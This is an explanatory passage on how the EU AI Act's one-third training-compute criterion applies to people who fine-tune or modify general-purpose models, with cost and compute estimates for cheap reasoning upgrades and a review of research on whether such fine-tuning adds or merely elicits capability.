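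However, the section on modifiers contains no such exception, and a lawyer could argue that the Commission left it out on purpose. The guidelines also state that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, so a significant change is necessary but not clearly sufficient. The guidelines' discussion of when someone must notify the Commission of a modified systemic-risk model refers to the compute threshold and mentions no other kind of modification.

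The strongest evidence for the narrow view is a different FAQ, on the European Commission's digital strategy website. There the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as using more than one-third of the original model's training compute. It adds that this high threshold keeps most fine-tuning and adaptation free of provider duties. The word "indicative" doesn't appear in that answer. Anyone who read only this FAQ would conclude that a $21 upgrade doesn't trigger provider duties, whatever it does to the model.

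In the FAQ's next answer, the Commission repeats that the guidelines are not binding and that a case-by-case assessment will always be needed. The answer on modifiers is therefore best read as a simplified description of the usual case. The guidelines are more authoritative, and under them compute is evidence of a significant change rather than the definition of one. So a modification that uses little compute could probably count in principle, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point. A modifier who had relied on the FAQ could also reasonably object to a fine, and the Commission, which alone can enforce these rules, has given no sign that it wants to pursue small modifications.

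Even if the Commission wanted to identify significant changes in capabilities, the guidelines would give it little help, because they set no benchmark or minimum gain. Tina's likely gain of a few points on a model that already reasoned would hardly qualify. The adapter that Bondarenko and colleagues trained for a 7-billion-parameter chat model is harder to classify, because it made the model much better at competition mathematics but worse at writing short programs. Equally good open models of the same size already existed, but that may not matter, since the test compares the modified model with its earlier version, not with other models. Researchers have since proposed tests that examine the change itself.

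### What a new provider has to do

Becoming a provider also requires placing the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Uploading a model to a public repository can count. According to the European Commission's Service Desk FAQ, internal use also counts, at least when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Someone who upgrades a model for personal use is therefore not its provider, however large the upgrade. The Act also doesn't cover models developed and used solely for scientific research.

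Under recital 109, modifiers who become providers have to document only the modification, not the whole model. Their copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data used in the modification. If a run like s1 made its modifier a provider, the summary would describe 1,000 questions and their reasoning traces. Some of the duties would no longer apply if the modifier released the result as open source. The table lists the duties as the European Commission describes them in the guidelines.

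| Duty | Ordinary modified model | Ordinary modified model, released as open source | Modified systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators (Article 53) | Yes, on the modification | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | Yes, on the modification | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes, for the added data | Yes, for the added data | Yes |
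| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes, for the added data | Yes, for the added data | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its weights are public along with information on its architecture and use. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A modifier whose base model came with a restrictive licence could therefore miss the exemption, because they may have to pass the restrictions on. The licence may still require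 credit to the original developer and include proportionate safety restrictions.

The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. The exemption doesn't apply if an upgraded model is available only on its provider's website and users must pay or see advertisements there. A provider can still offer optional paid support alongside a free download. So two people could make the same upgrade with the same data, and the one who published the weights would have fewer duties than the one who sold access. Both would still need a copyright policy and a data summary, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training data.

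The duties are much heavier when the original is a systemic-risk model. If modifying such a model makes the modifier a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also among the most capable. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and report its compute estimate. It must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The guidelines limit the documentation and data duties to the modification, but they don't state such a limit for these safety duties. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, but it has to comply while the Commission considers the argument.

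Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it does not pass any compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is the clearest route in the Act by which ability alone could bring a modified model under strict rules, but the small upgraded models in the experiments described above fall far short of that level. The Commission would still have to decide whether the modifier or the original developer was the provider of the designated model.

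Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the extra time can also cover later versions that they release themselves. It may not cover third parties. The law firm Clifford Chance argues in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model from 2 August 2025 onwards. On that view, a modifier could have duties two years before the original provider.

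### The rules in December 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, said in a FAQ from around that time that it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report on the FAQ, adds that the AI Office expects to use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

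On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December 2026). The Commission is also drafting rules on the procedure for fines. These would normally give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). If the Commission adopts these rules, a modifier who misjudges the one-third criterion today could still face a fine in the 2030s.

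The criterion appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission gives 18 July 2025 as the guidelines' publication date, as does the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*. Mayer Brown's update of 30 July 2026 dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Both dates are almost certainly mistakes, since the content it describes, including the 10^23 FLOP indicator and the deadlines, matches the 2025 text. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as it gains experience and may amend or withdraw them, but no revised version seems to have appeared.

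The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models may change first. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust it through a delegated act, without a full new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. At that point, according to the report, the Commission had not committed to one. The Act's text still gave 10^25 in July. A higher threshold would automatically raise the fallback for modifiers of systemic-risk models whose training compute is unknown, since the guidelines set that fallback at a third of whatever threshold is in force. The relative one-third test would not change.

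## How far below the EU threshold do cheap upgrades fall?

The cheap upgrades described above fall short of the one-third criterion by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. The estimates below are rough, but most could be wrong by a factor of ten without putting an upgrade over the threshold. Much larger projects come near the threshold, and one commercial coding model seems to be well above it.

### Tina's $8 run

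The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accepts estimates of training compute based on chip time. Its worked example for Nvidia's H100 chip uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that training runs at half that speed.

Wang and colleagues paid $8 to train Tina up to its best checkpoint, at about $1 per chip-hour, which makes 8 chip-hours. Their L40S chips are slower than an H100. Treating them as H100s running at full speed therefore gives a ceiling:

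8 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The same two chips wrote the model's attempts and trained the adapter, so this figure covers both.

For the other side of the comparison, the Commission lists eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters, with estimates of their training compute. One of them, Model D, has 1.54 billion parameters and processed 18 trillion training tokens. It is about the size of the model that Tina started from, so it can stand in for it:

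6 × 1.54 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP

A third of that is 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,900 times Tina's ceiling. The choice of stand-in matters little, because the eight models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and Tina would fall short by a factor of about 900 to 7,600. Wang and colleagues also write that a training step usually took less than a minute, which would allow up to 15 chip-hours for the 450 steps instead of 8 and roughly halve the shortfall.

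The Commission's other method, which counts tokens, puts Tina much further below the threshold. In 450 steps the model made 450 × 8 × 4 = 14,400 attempts. Wang and colleagues limited each problem to 512 tokens and each attempt to 3,584, so the run processed at most 59 million tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, that is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 100,000 times less than a third of Model D's training compute.

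The two estimates for the same run differ by a factor of about 50. Part of the gap comes from treating the chips as H100s. The rest is probably unused capacity, since chips run far below peak speed when generating text one token at a time. The Commission's assumption of 50 per cent utilisation suits large pretraining runs better than small reinforcement-learning runs, so a modifier who used it for a small reinforcement-learning run would overstate the computation.

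### The larger runs

Training s1 took about 7 H100-hours. At half of peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run used about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than Tina's ceiling. s1 started from a model with 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba pretrained that model on 18 trillion tokens, the same number as Model D, pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU threshold would be a third of that, or about 90,000 times what s1 used.

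The table repeats the calculation for two of the more expensive runs. It uses the rough cost estimates given earlier and assumes $3 per H100-hour and 18 trillion pretraining tokens for both. The last column is the price of enough H100 time to reach the threshold.

| Run | Computation used (FLOP) | A third of the original's (FLOP) | Shortfall | Cost of reaching a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, 1.5B, $8 | at most 2.8 × 10^19 | 5.5 × 10^22 | at least 1,900 times | $93,000 |
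| s1, 32B, $21 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 90,000 times | $1.9 million |
| Li and colleagues, 32B, 17,000 traces, about $360 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5,500 times | $1.9 million |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 7B, 1.2 million traces, about $5,000 | 3 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 85 times | $430,000 |

The pretraining token counts are assumptions. The Commission's example language models were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens, so the true thresholds could be about five times lower or twice as high. Even at the lower end, the largest run in the table would be about 15 times below the threshold.

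Counting tokens gives a check on that last run, because the number of parameters cancels out of the one-third criterion. The threshold is a third of 18 trillion tokens, or 6 trillion. Bondarenko and colleagues went through 1.2 million traces five times, so the run would have reached the threshold only if each trace averaged a million tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens per trace, which is long, a modifier would have to go through the whole collection 500 times. Few people would do that, since a model has little left to learn from text it has already seen hundreds of times. Someone using written solutions to upgrade a model's reasoning would therefore run out of good traces long before the modification met the Commission's criterion.

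### What the fallback thresholds cost

The fixed thresholds for originals of unknown training compute are much easier to reach:

- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for an ordinary general-purpose model, costs about $56,000 in H100 time at half of peak speed, or $28,000 at full speed.
- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a systemic-risk model, costs about $5.6 million, or $2.8 million at full speed.

Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP implies about $2.3 million for the second threshold, close to the full-speed figure. Their prices were optimistic, and real runs don't reach full speed.

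A start-up or a well-funded university group could afford $56,000. The fallback threshold is close to the relative threshold for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but about 35 times lower for a 32-billion-parameter model. The run by Bondarenko and colleagues falls short of the relative threshold by a factor of 85, but of the fallback by a factor of only about 11. Someone who modifies a mid-sized model could therefore become a provider by spending tens of thousands of dollars if the model's developer has not disclosed the token count, whereas the same run on a well-documented model would fall far below the threshold.

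These prices also depend on the number format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer who trains in an 8-bit format can reach a threshold for less money, without necessarily getting a better model.

### What the Commission leaves out of the count

For an ordinary model, only the computation that directly updates the parameters counts. For a systemic-risk model, and for checking whether a model is one, the Commission uses a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table shows how each measure treats several items. The Commission doesn't address each item for ordinary models, so some entries in the first column follow from the definition.

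| Computation | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning passes that update the parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Writing synthetic training data that is public | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training the weights that a developer merged or started from | Not stated | Counts |
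| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training separate reward models | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Testing, and failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify under this scheme. The passes that adjust the parameters clearly count, but the model also has to write its attempts first. A modifier could describe that as generating synthetic data, which would probably exclude it for an ordinary model. A regulator could answer that writing the attempts contributes directly, because no update happens without them. When training updates all the parameters, writing the attempts accounts for about a quarter of the total compute, since writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. For an adapter run like Tina's, the share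 is nearer a third, because learning takes only four operations per frozen parameter. The share would be larger for a developer who generated many attempts and trained on only a few.

Distillation gains most from these rules. Suppose a teacher writes a trace, and a student then trains on it once. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token, and the student uses six. So:

writing ÷ training = (2 × teacher's parameters) ÷ (6 × student's parameters)

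Generating the trace takes more computation than training the student on it whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, generation takes about seven times as much.

Discarded traces add to this. The s1 researchers used only 1,000 of their 59,029 traces, and Google hasn't published the size of the model that wrote them. If that model were only as large as the student, and all the traces were equally long, writing them would have taken about 20 times as much computation as one training pass over the chosen 1,000. The Commission gives a similar example for systemic-risk models, in which a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10, and must count the computation behind all 100. None of this applied to s1, because its starting model wasn't a systemic-risk model and the researchers published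 their data.

Even if the teacher were ten times the student's size, counting the compute used to generate the traces would leave s1's total hundreds of times below the threshold of a third of the original model's compute. The teacher's training is the only excluded item large enough to put s1 over the threshold. If the teacher was trained with 10^25 FLOP, a plausible figure for a leading model, that training alone would be almost nine times s1's threshold.

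It makes sense to leave out the teacher's training compute, because its developer trained it for other purposes and the same compute would count again for every student. Anyone who downloaded a thousand published traces would become responsible for a training run they had nothing to do with. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. But with both left out, the count for a distilled upgrade omits most of the compute that made the upgrade good. Two runs with the same FLOP count can produce very different results because one used a better teacher, and the criterion doesn't capture that difference.

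The exclusion for public data also means that a developer near the systemic-risk threshold could lower its count by publishing the synthetic data it trained on. Publication might be welcome, since outsiders could then study the data, but it wouldn't change the model's capabilities.

### DeepSeek's R1 and Cursor's Composer 2

Reports on large models often give later training as a share, s, of total compute. The Commission's ratio instead compares later training with the original model's compute, and equals s ÷ (1 − s). A third of the original's compute is therefore a quarter of the total.

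DeepSeek made R1 by training its own earlier model, V3, to reason at length. An estimated 20 per cent or so of R1's compute came after pretraining, which equals about 25 per cent of the pretraining compute, against a threshold of 33 per cent. The criterion didn't apply because DeepSeek was modifying its own model. But on this estimate, another company could have done the same work on V3's open weights, and made one of the best-known reasoning models, while staying below the threshold. The estimate is rough and the margin small, so such a company might instead have exceeded it.

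The clearest candidate for a modification above the EU threshold is Composer 2, a programming model released in March 2026 by Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor. After users spotted references to Kimi, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model family, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which it hadn't mentioned at launch. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model.

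On that figure, Cursor's own training used three times the original's compute, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a matching scale. The company first continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks, updating all the parameters. Robinson's figure is a company's claim about its own product, made under pressure to show that the product was more than a renamed Kimi. It may also include compute that the Commission wouldn't count, but the modification would reach the threshold even if only a ninth of Cursor's compute counted.

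Cursor could raise two objections to being called a provider. First, it could argue that it had Moonshot's agreement. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot wrote that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through the model host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. But an agreement to use a model is different from modifying it on the original developer's behalf, and Cursor sells Composer under its own name. Second, Cursor could argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be general-purpose, like a model that only transcribes speech. This argument looks weak because Composer 2 edits code, runs commands, searches the web, answers questions and writes plans, although Cursor describes the model as specialised entirely in coding.

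If Cursor is a provider, it has to publish a summary of the data it added. *Composer 2.5*, the successor Cursor trained by the same recipe, shows why such a summary is needed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

Composer 2 might also be a systemic-risk model, because cumulative training compute includes the training of any weights that a developer started from. If Robinson's figure of a quarter is right, Composer 2's total is four times Kimi K2.5's, and it passes 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5's is above 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the formula counts only the 32 billion that are active for each token. At that size, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2.5 would need about 52 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 FLOP itself.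 So a modifier could turn a model below the threshold into one that the law presumes to be among the most capable, and would then have to notify the Commission.

### Which model is the original?

Composer 2 is one step away from a pretrained model, while Tina is two steps away because DeepSeek's distillation came between Alibaba's pretraining and the adapter. Applying the one-third criterion requires deciding which model counts as the original at each step.

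Any extra training Alibaba gave its own Qwen model, in mathematics for example, would add to the original model's compute without creating a new model.

For DeepSeek's step, the original model is Alibaba's. If DeepSeek trained the small distilled model on 800,000 examples, as it did the 32-billion-parameter one, and each example had a generous 16,000 tokens, one pass would cover about 13 billion tokens. Reaching a third of 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 470 passes, so DeepSeek was almost certainly far below the threshold.

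For Tina's step there are three possible answers:

- If the original is Alibaba's model, its training compute is about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP.
- If it is DeepSeek's version with its whole history, the figure is the same to within 1 per cent, because the distillation added so little.
- If it is DeepSeek's version and only DeepSeek's own training counts, the figure is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP for each pass over the examples.

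Under the last answer, the threshold would be a third of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4 × 10^19, and Tina's ceiling of 2.8 × 10^19 would reach about 70 per cent of it. But that answer is hard to defend. The Commission defines an ordinary model's training compute as all the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model, and Alibaba's pretraining set nearly all of the parameter values in DeepSeek's version. Still, the explicit instruction to include inherited weights appears only in the rules for cumulative compute, so including them for ordinary models is a matter of interpretation.

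On the sensible reading, in which a model's training compute includes all earlier modifications, each modification raises the threshold for the next one. If each modifier uses just under a third of all the compute used before them, the total grows by a factor of about 4/3 at each step. After three steps it is about 2.4 times the original, and nobody has become a provider. Counting all modifications since Alibaba's release together would close this gap, but the Commission doesn't ask for that, and a modifier at the end of a long chain might be unable to find out what earlier modifiers had done.

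None of this changes the result for small upgrades. Even at the upper bound for Tina's compute, it would take about 1,900 successive runs of that size to reach a third of the original model's compute. The choice of which model counts as the original matters for projects like Composer 2. A company that modified Composer 2 further would face a threshold of a third of Kimi's compute if Kimi is the original, and a threshold four times as high if Composer 2 is the original.

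The chain also affects what the public can learn about a model. If Alibaba is a provider under the Act, it has to publish a summary of its training data. Under the one-third criterion, DeepSeek would not have to do the same for its 800,000 examples, nor would Wang and colleagues for their 7,000 problems, although the model learned to reason from those data.

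## Do bigger fine-tuning runs add more capability?

Among the cheapest upgrades, those that cost more have not reliably added more capability. Much larger reinforcement-learning runs gain from more computation, but the gains shrink as the runs grow and depend heavily on the starting model and training method. An upgrade can also raise test scores as much as several times more pretraining would, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

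### What Tina's runs cost and scored

Wang and colleagues trained adapters for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven collections of problems, using one collection twice with different rewards. The eight runs cost between $4 and $84 each. The table gives each run's average score over the six benchmarks at its best checkpoint and at the last one they tested. The cost up to the best checkpoint is an estimate that assumes one chip-minute per training step, the rate implied by the paper's totals.

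| Source of problems | Number of problems | Cost of whole run | Cost to best checkpoint | Best average | Last average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 1,390 | $4 | $2 | 48.47 | 44.99 |
| Open-RS (the "$9" model) | 7,000 | $15 | $8 | 50.60 | 44.72 |
| Open-RS, different reward | 7,000 | $15 | $8 | 49.45 | 45.32 |
| Open-S1 | 18,600 | $40 | $13 | 48.56 | 43.42 |
| STILL-3 | 33,000 | $59 | $33 | 48.16 | 44.13 |
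| OpenR1 | 93,700 | $59 | $25 | 49.26 | 44.69 |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | $84 | $17 | 48.38 | 44.20 |
| OpenThoughts | 66,100 | $84 | $42 | 49.19 | 45.82 |

(The paper rounds the cost of the "$9" model's whole run to $15 in one place and $14 in another.)

At their best checkpoints, all eight models scored well above the starting model's 41.18, but the scores did not rise with cost. The $4 run reached 48.47, slightly above the 48.38 from the $84 run on DeepScaleR's problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that with adapters "less compute can yield more performance".

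The last checkpoints average between 43.4 and 45.8, with a mean of 44.7. The starting model averages about 44.5 when its contest scores come from ten test runs instead of one. So by the end of training, the adapters had added almost nothing that these tests could detect, regardless of cost. Continued training could also lower scores. When the adapter was trained on DeepScaleR's problems, its average fell from 48.4 at step 1,000 to 34.5 at step 2,500, then recovered to 44.2. Chance can't explain that drop, because the score on MATH500, which has 500 problems, fell from 86.2 to 75.0.

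Adapter size made little difference either. Wang and colleagues repeated the LIMR run with adapter ranks from 4 to 64, a sixteenfold range in trained parameters, and the best averages stayed between 46.95 and 48.92 with no clear trend.

These results are limited as evidence about scale because they come from one small model that could already reason and rest on the same small, noisy contests as the headline scores. The two runs with the highest best scores also had the most checkpoints tested, 17 each, so they had the most chances of a lucky score. The range of spending is also narrow. Even the $84 runs used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.2 per cent of what the model's pretraining probably took, so Tina can't show what a run near the EU threshold would do.

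Larger runs may help more when they train all the parameters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the $3,629 DeepScaleR model averaged 48.74, while the three models from the much cheaper Open-RS project averaged between 41.60 and 46.06.

Fine-tuning on more written solutions also seems to help, up to a point. Li and colleagues found that 16,000 traces from DeepSeek's R1 raised their 32-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 54.2 to 69.4, and that scores kept improving up to 64,000 traces. Bondarenko and colleagues fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 37 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on 350,000 R1 traces and 61 per cent after a separate run on the 1.2 million traces of OpenThoughts3. However, the two collections came from different teacher models, and Bondarenko and colleagues think that the quality of the data mattered as well as the quantity.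 An adapter they trained on both collections together scored 44 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 56 per cent for one trained on OpenThoughts3 alone, though its GPQA score was higher, at 48 per cent compared with 43.

### Was the ability already there?

One explanation for gains from inexpensive fine-tuning is elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the model already acquired in pretraining. If so, a short run may be enough to teach the model when and how to use that ability, and a longer run would add little. Alternatively, fine-tuning may add abilities the model didn't have, in which case more training should usually add more capability.

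Wang and colleagues favour elicitation. They suggest that an adapter quickly learns the form of a good solution, such as working in steps and laying them out as the reward requires, while leaving the model's knowledge mostly untouched. They cite the training logs, where the reward for correct format peaked or became unstable at some point in most runs, often when the solutions were at their shortest. The reward for correct answers showed no corresponding change. The best checkpoint usually came just before or around that point, so the useful learning may have ended once the model had learned the form.

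This is a hypothesis, and the logs support it only weakly. Which checkpoint scored best depended partly on luck. DeepSeek had also already trained the starting model to write long reasoned solutions, so it had less to learn about the form of a solution than an ordinary chat model would.

Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly by corrupting 4,618 correct traces in different ways and training the same 32-billion-parameter chat model on each version. The table gives selected averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

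| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Intact traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Every digit replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, only the final write-up kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

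Training on traces with wrong answers still produced two-thirds of the gain, as did training on traces without the words that signal second thoughts. Putting the steps in random order eliminated the gain. With two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used 45 times as many of those words as before training and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average fell to 53.5. So the model had to learn a coherent order of steps, and using more of those words and writing more didn't help on their own.

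These results fit elicitation well, because a model can't learn much mathematics from traces in which most of the digits are random. They also fit Li and colleagues' finding that models that sometimes solved a problem in a few tries gained far more from training than models that rarely did. But content still matters to some degree. Replacing every digit ruined the model, and a trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps. Each version got only one training run, so gaps of three or four points could be due to chance, but the losses from damaging the order of steps are too large to be noise.

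Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine pairs of models, each a pretrained model and a reasoning model built from it. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each reasoning model they identified 5 to 15 recurring kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each kind they found a vector, a list of numbers that pushes the pretrained model towards that kind of step when added to its internal signals.

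In tests of these vectors, both models processed the same text as the pretrained model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the software used that model's internal signals to choose a vector to add to the pretrained model. The pretrained model's parameters stayed the same. If steering alone closes most of the gap between the two models, the pretrained model probably had the skills already.

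How much steering helped depended on how the developer had trained the reasoning model. With four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed on average about 76 per cent of the gap between the pretrained and reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Steering only about 12 per cent of its tokens raised the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, against 97.2 for the reasoning model. With four models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, steering closed only 11 per cent of the gap on average, and none of it for the two smallest. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the model worse than no steering, so the vectors' directions mattered.

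Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could reflect the limits of their method. The high figure is also uncertain, because the reasoning model guided the pretrained model throughout and may have contributed more than timing.

This appears to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, whose model learned from a teacher's traces and seemed to gain mostly their form. The amount of training may explain the difference. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its 32-billion-parameter distilled model, while Li and colleagues used a few thousand in their tests of damaged traces. A few thousand traces may bring out what a strong model can already do, while hundreds of thousands may also teach it new skills. This explanation is a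 guess, because Venhoff and colleagues did not test a lightly distilled model. On their account, DeepSeek's distillation gave Tina new skills, and the $8 of reinforcement learning adjusted how it used them.

For regulators, elicitation means that the base model, not the computation spent on an upgrade, limits how much ability the upgrade brings out.

### Upgrades with almost no new training

Steering a pretrained model is not a practical upgrade, because the reasoning model has to run alongside it, and anyone who has the reasoning model can simply use that. Copying the difference between two models' weights is more practical. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. Both had learned from the same school mathematics problems, one from written solutions only and the other with reinforcement learning as well. They subtracted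 the weights of one from the other and added the result to Alibaba's ordinary chat model:

reasoning vector = weights after reinforcement learning − weights after supervised training

upgraded model = chat model + reasoning vector

This takes one subtraction and one addition per parameter. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that is about 3 × 10^9 operations, the same as generating one token. Tina's $8 run used at least a hundred million times as many operations.

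The vector raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 45.1 to 47.7 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 55.3 to 58.9. Adding the instruction "Think step by step" brought the scores to 50.0 and 60.3. The largest gain was on BigBenchHard, a set of logic and language puzzles, where the smaller model's score rose from 6.7 to 16.9 per cent with the vector alone. Subtracting the vector cut the smaller model's GSM8K score to 33.4 per cent, which suggests that the vector carries something that matters for reasoning.

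The gains are smaller than the paper's summary implies. Its headline figures compare the upgraded model with the extra instruction to the original model without it, so they mix the effect of the vector with the effect of the prompt. Zbeeb and colleagues ran each test only once, and the original model may have scored below its real ability. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had no chat training, scored 71.5 on GSM8K, compared with 60.3 for the upgraded chat model, although the two teams used different prompts and scoring.

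The models must have the same architecture and vocabulary and should come from the same pretrained model, and someone has to train the donor first. A finished adapter meets these conditions for its own base model, because the product BA in LoRA is itself a weight difference. One person can pay for a reasoning adapter, and thousands of others can add it to their copies at almost no cost. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission's guidelines don't specify whether the computation used to produce merged weights counts.

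### Large reinforcement-learning runs

The strongest evidence that bigger runs add capability comes from the leading AI companies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the training after pretraining, on a smaller model. Companies would be unlikely to use this much compute if it brought no gains. But they also changed data, methods and sometimes the base model between releases, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of compute.

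In controlled experiments, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that the early stages of a long run predicted its final performance when the method was carefully chosen. It also found that different methods levelled off at different performance levels, however much computation they received. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), also a controlled study, reports that gains in mathematical reasoning follow a power law, a smooth curve like those known from pretraining.

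*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, fits well over a limited range of compute. If raising training spending from $100 to $1,000 added five points, adding another five would require raising it to $10,000. An S-shaped version of the law, which flattens towards a ceiling, fits about equally well.

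The paper also offers a mathematical account of why these laws hold. It assumes that after a certain point the model stops getting better at carrying out any given strategy, and that further training only makes it more likely to choose one that works. This is a form of elicitation, and it produces steady gains from more computation. Large runs could therefore succeed without adding new skills, though their success does show that a small run may leave much of a model's ability unused. However, the derivation only covers training on a single problem, and it is an assumption that the model's other skills stay frozen.

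How well a model performs after reinforcement learning also depends on its pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute used for each stage in a controlled setting. A model's loss after pretraining strongly predicted how many problems it solved on the first attempt after reinforcement learning. The same amount of fine-tuning compute can therefore produce models of very different ability. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which gains from later training could level off as both kinds of compute grew.

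Tina's flat results don't contradict these studies. Its runs covered a narrow range of spending on one small model, the method may have been close to the best it could do, and the tests were too noisy to detect gains of a point or two.

Even a large reinforcement-learning run can stay below the EU threshold. DeepSeek used 100,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a model related to R1 that learned to reason without a teacher's traces. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, that run used 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute, about a ninth of what the one-third criterion requires. The earlier estimate of about 20 per cent is for R1 and covers all compute after pretraining.

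### Measuring an upgrade in pretraining compute

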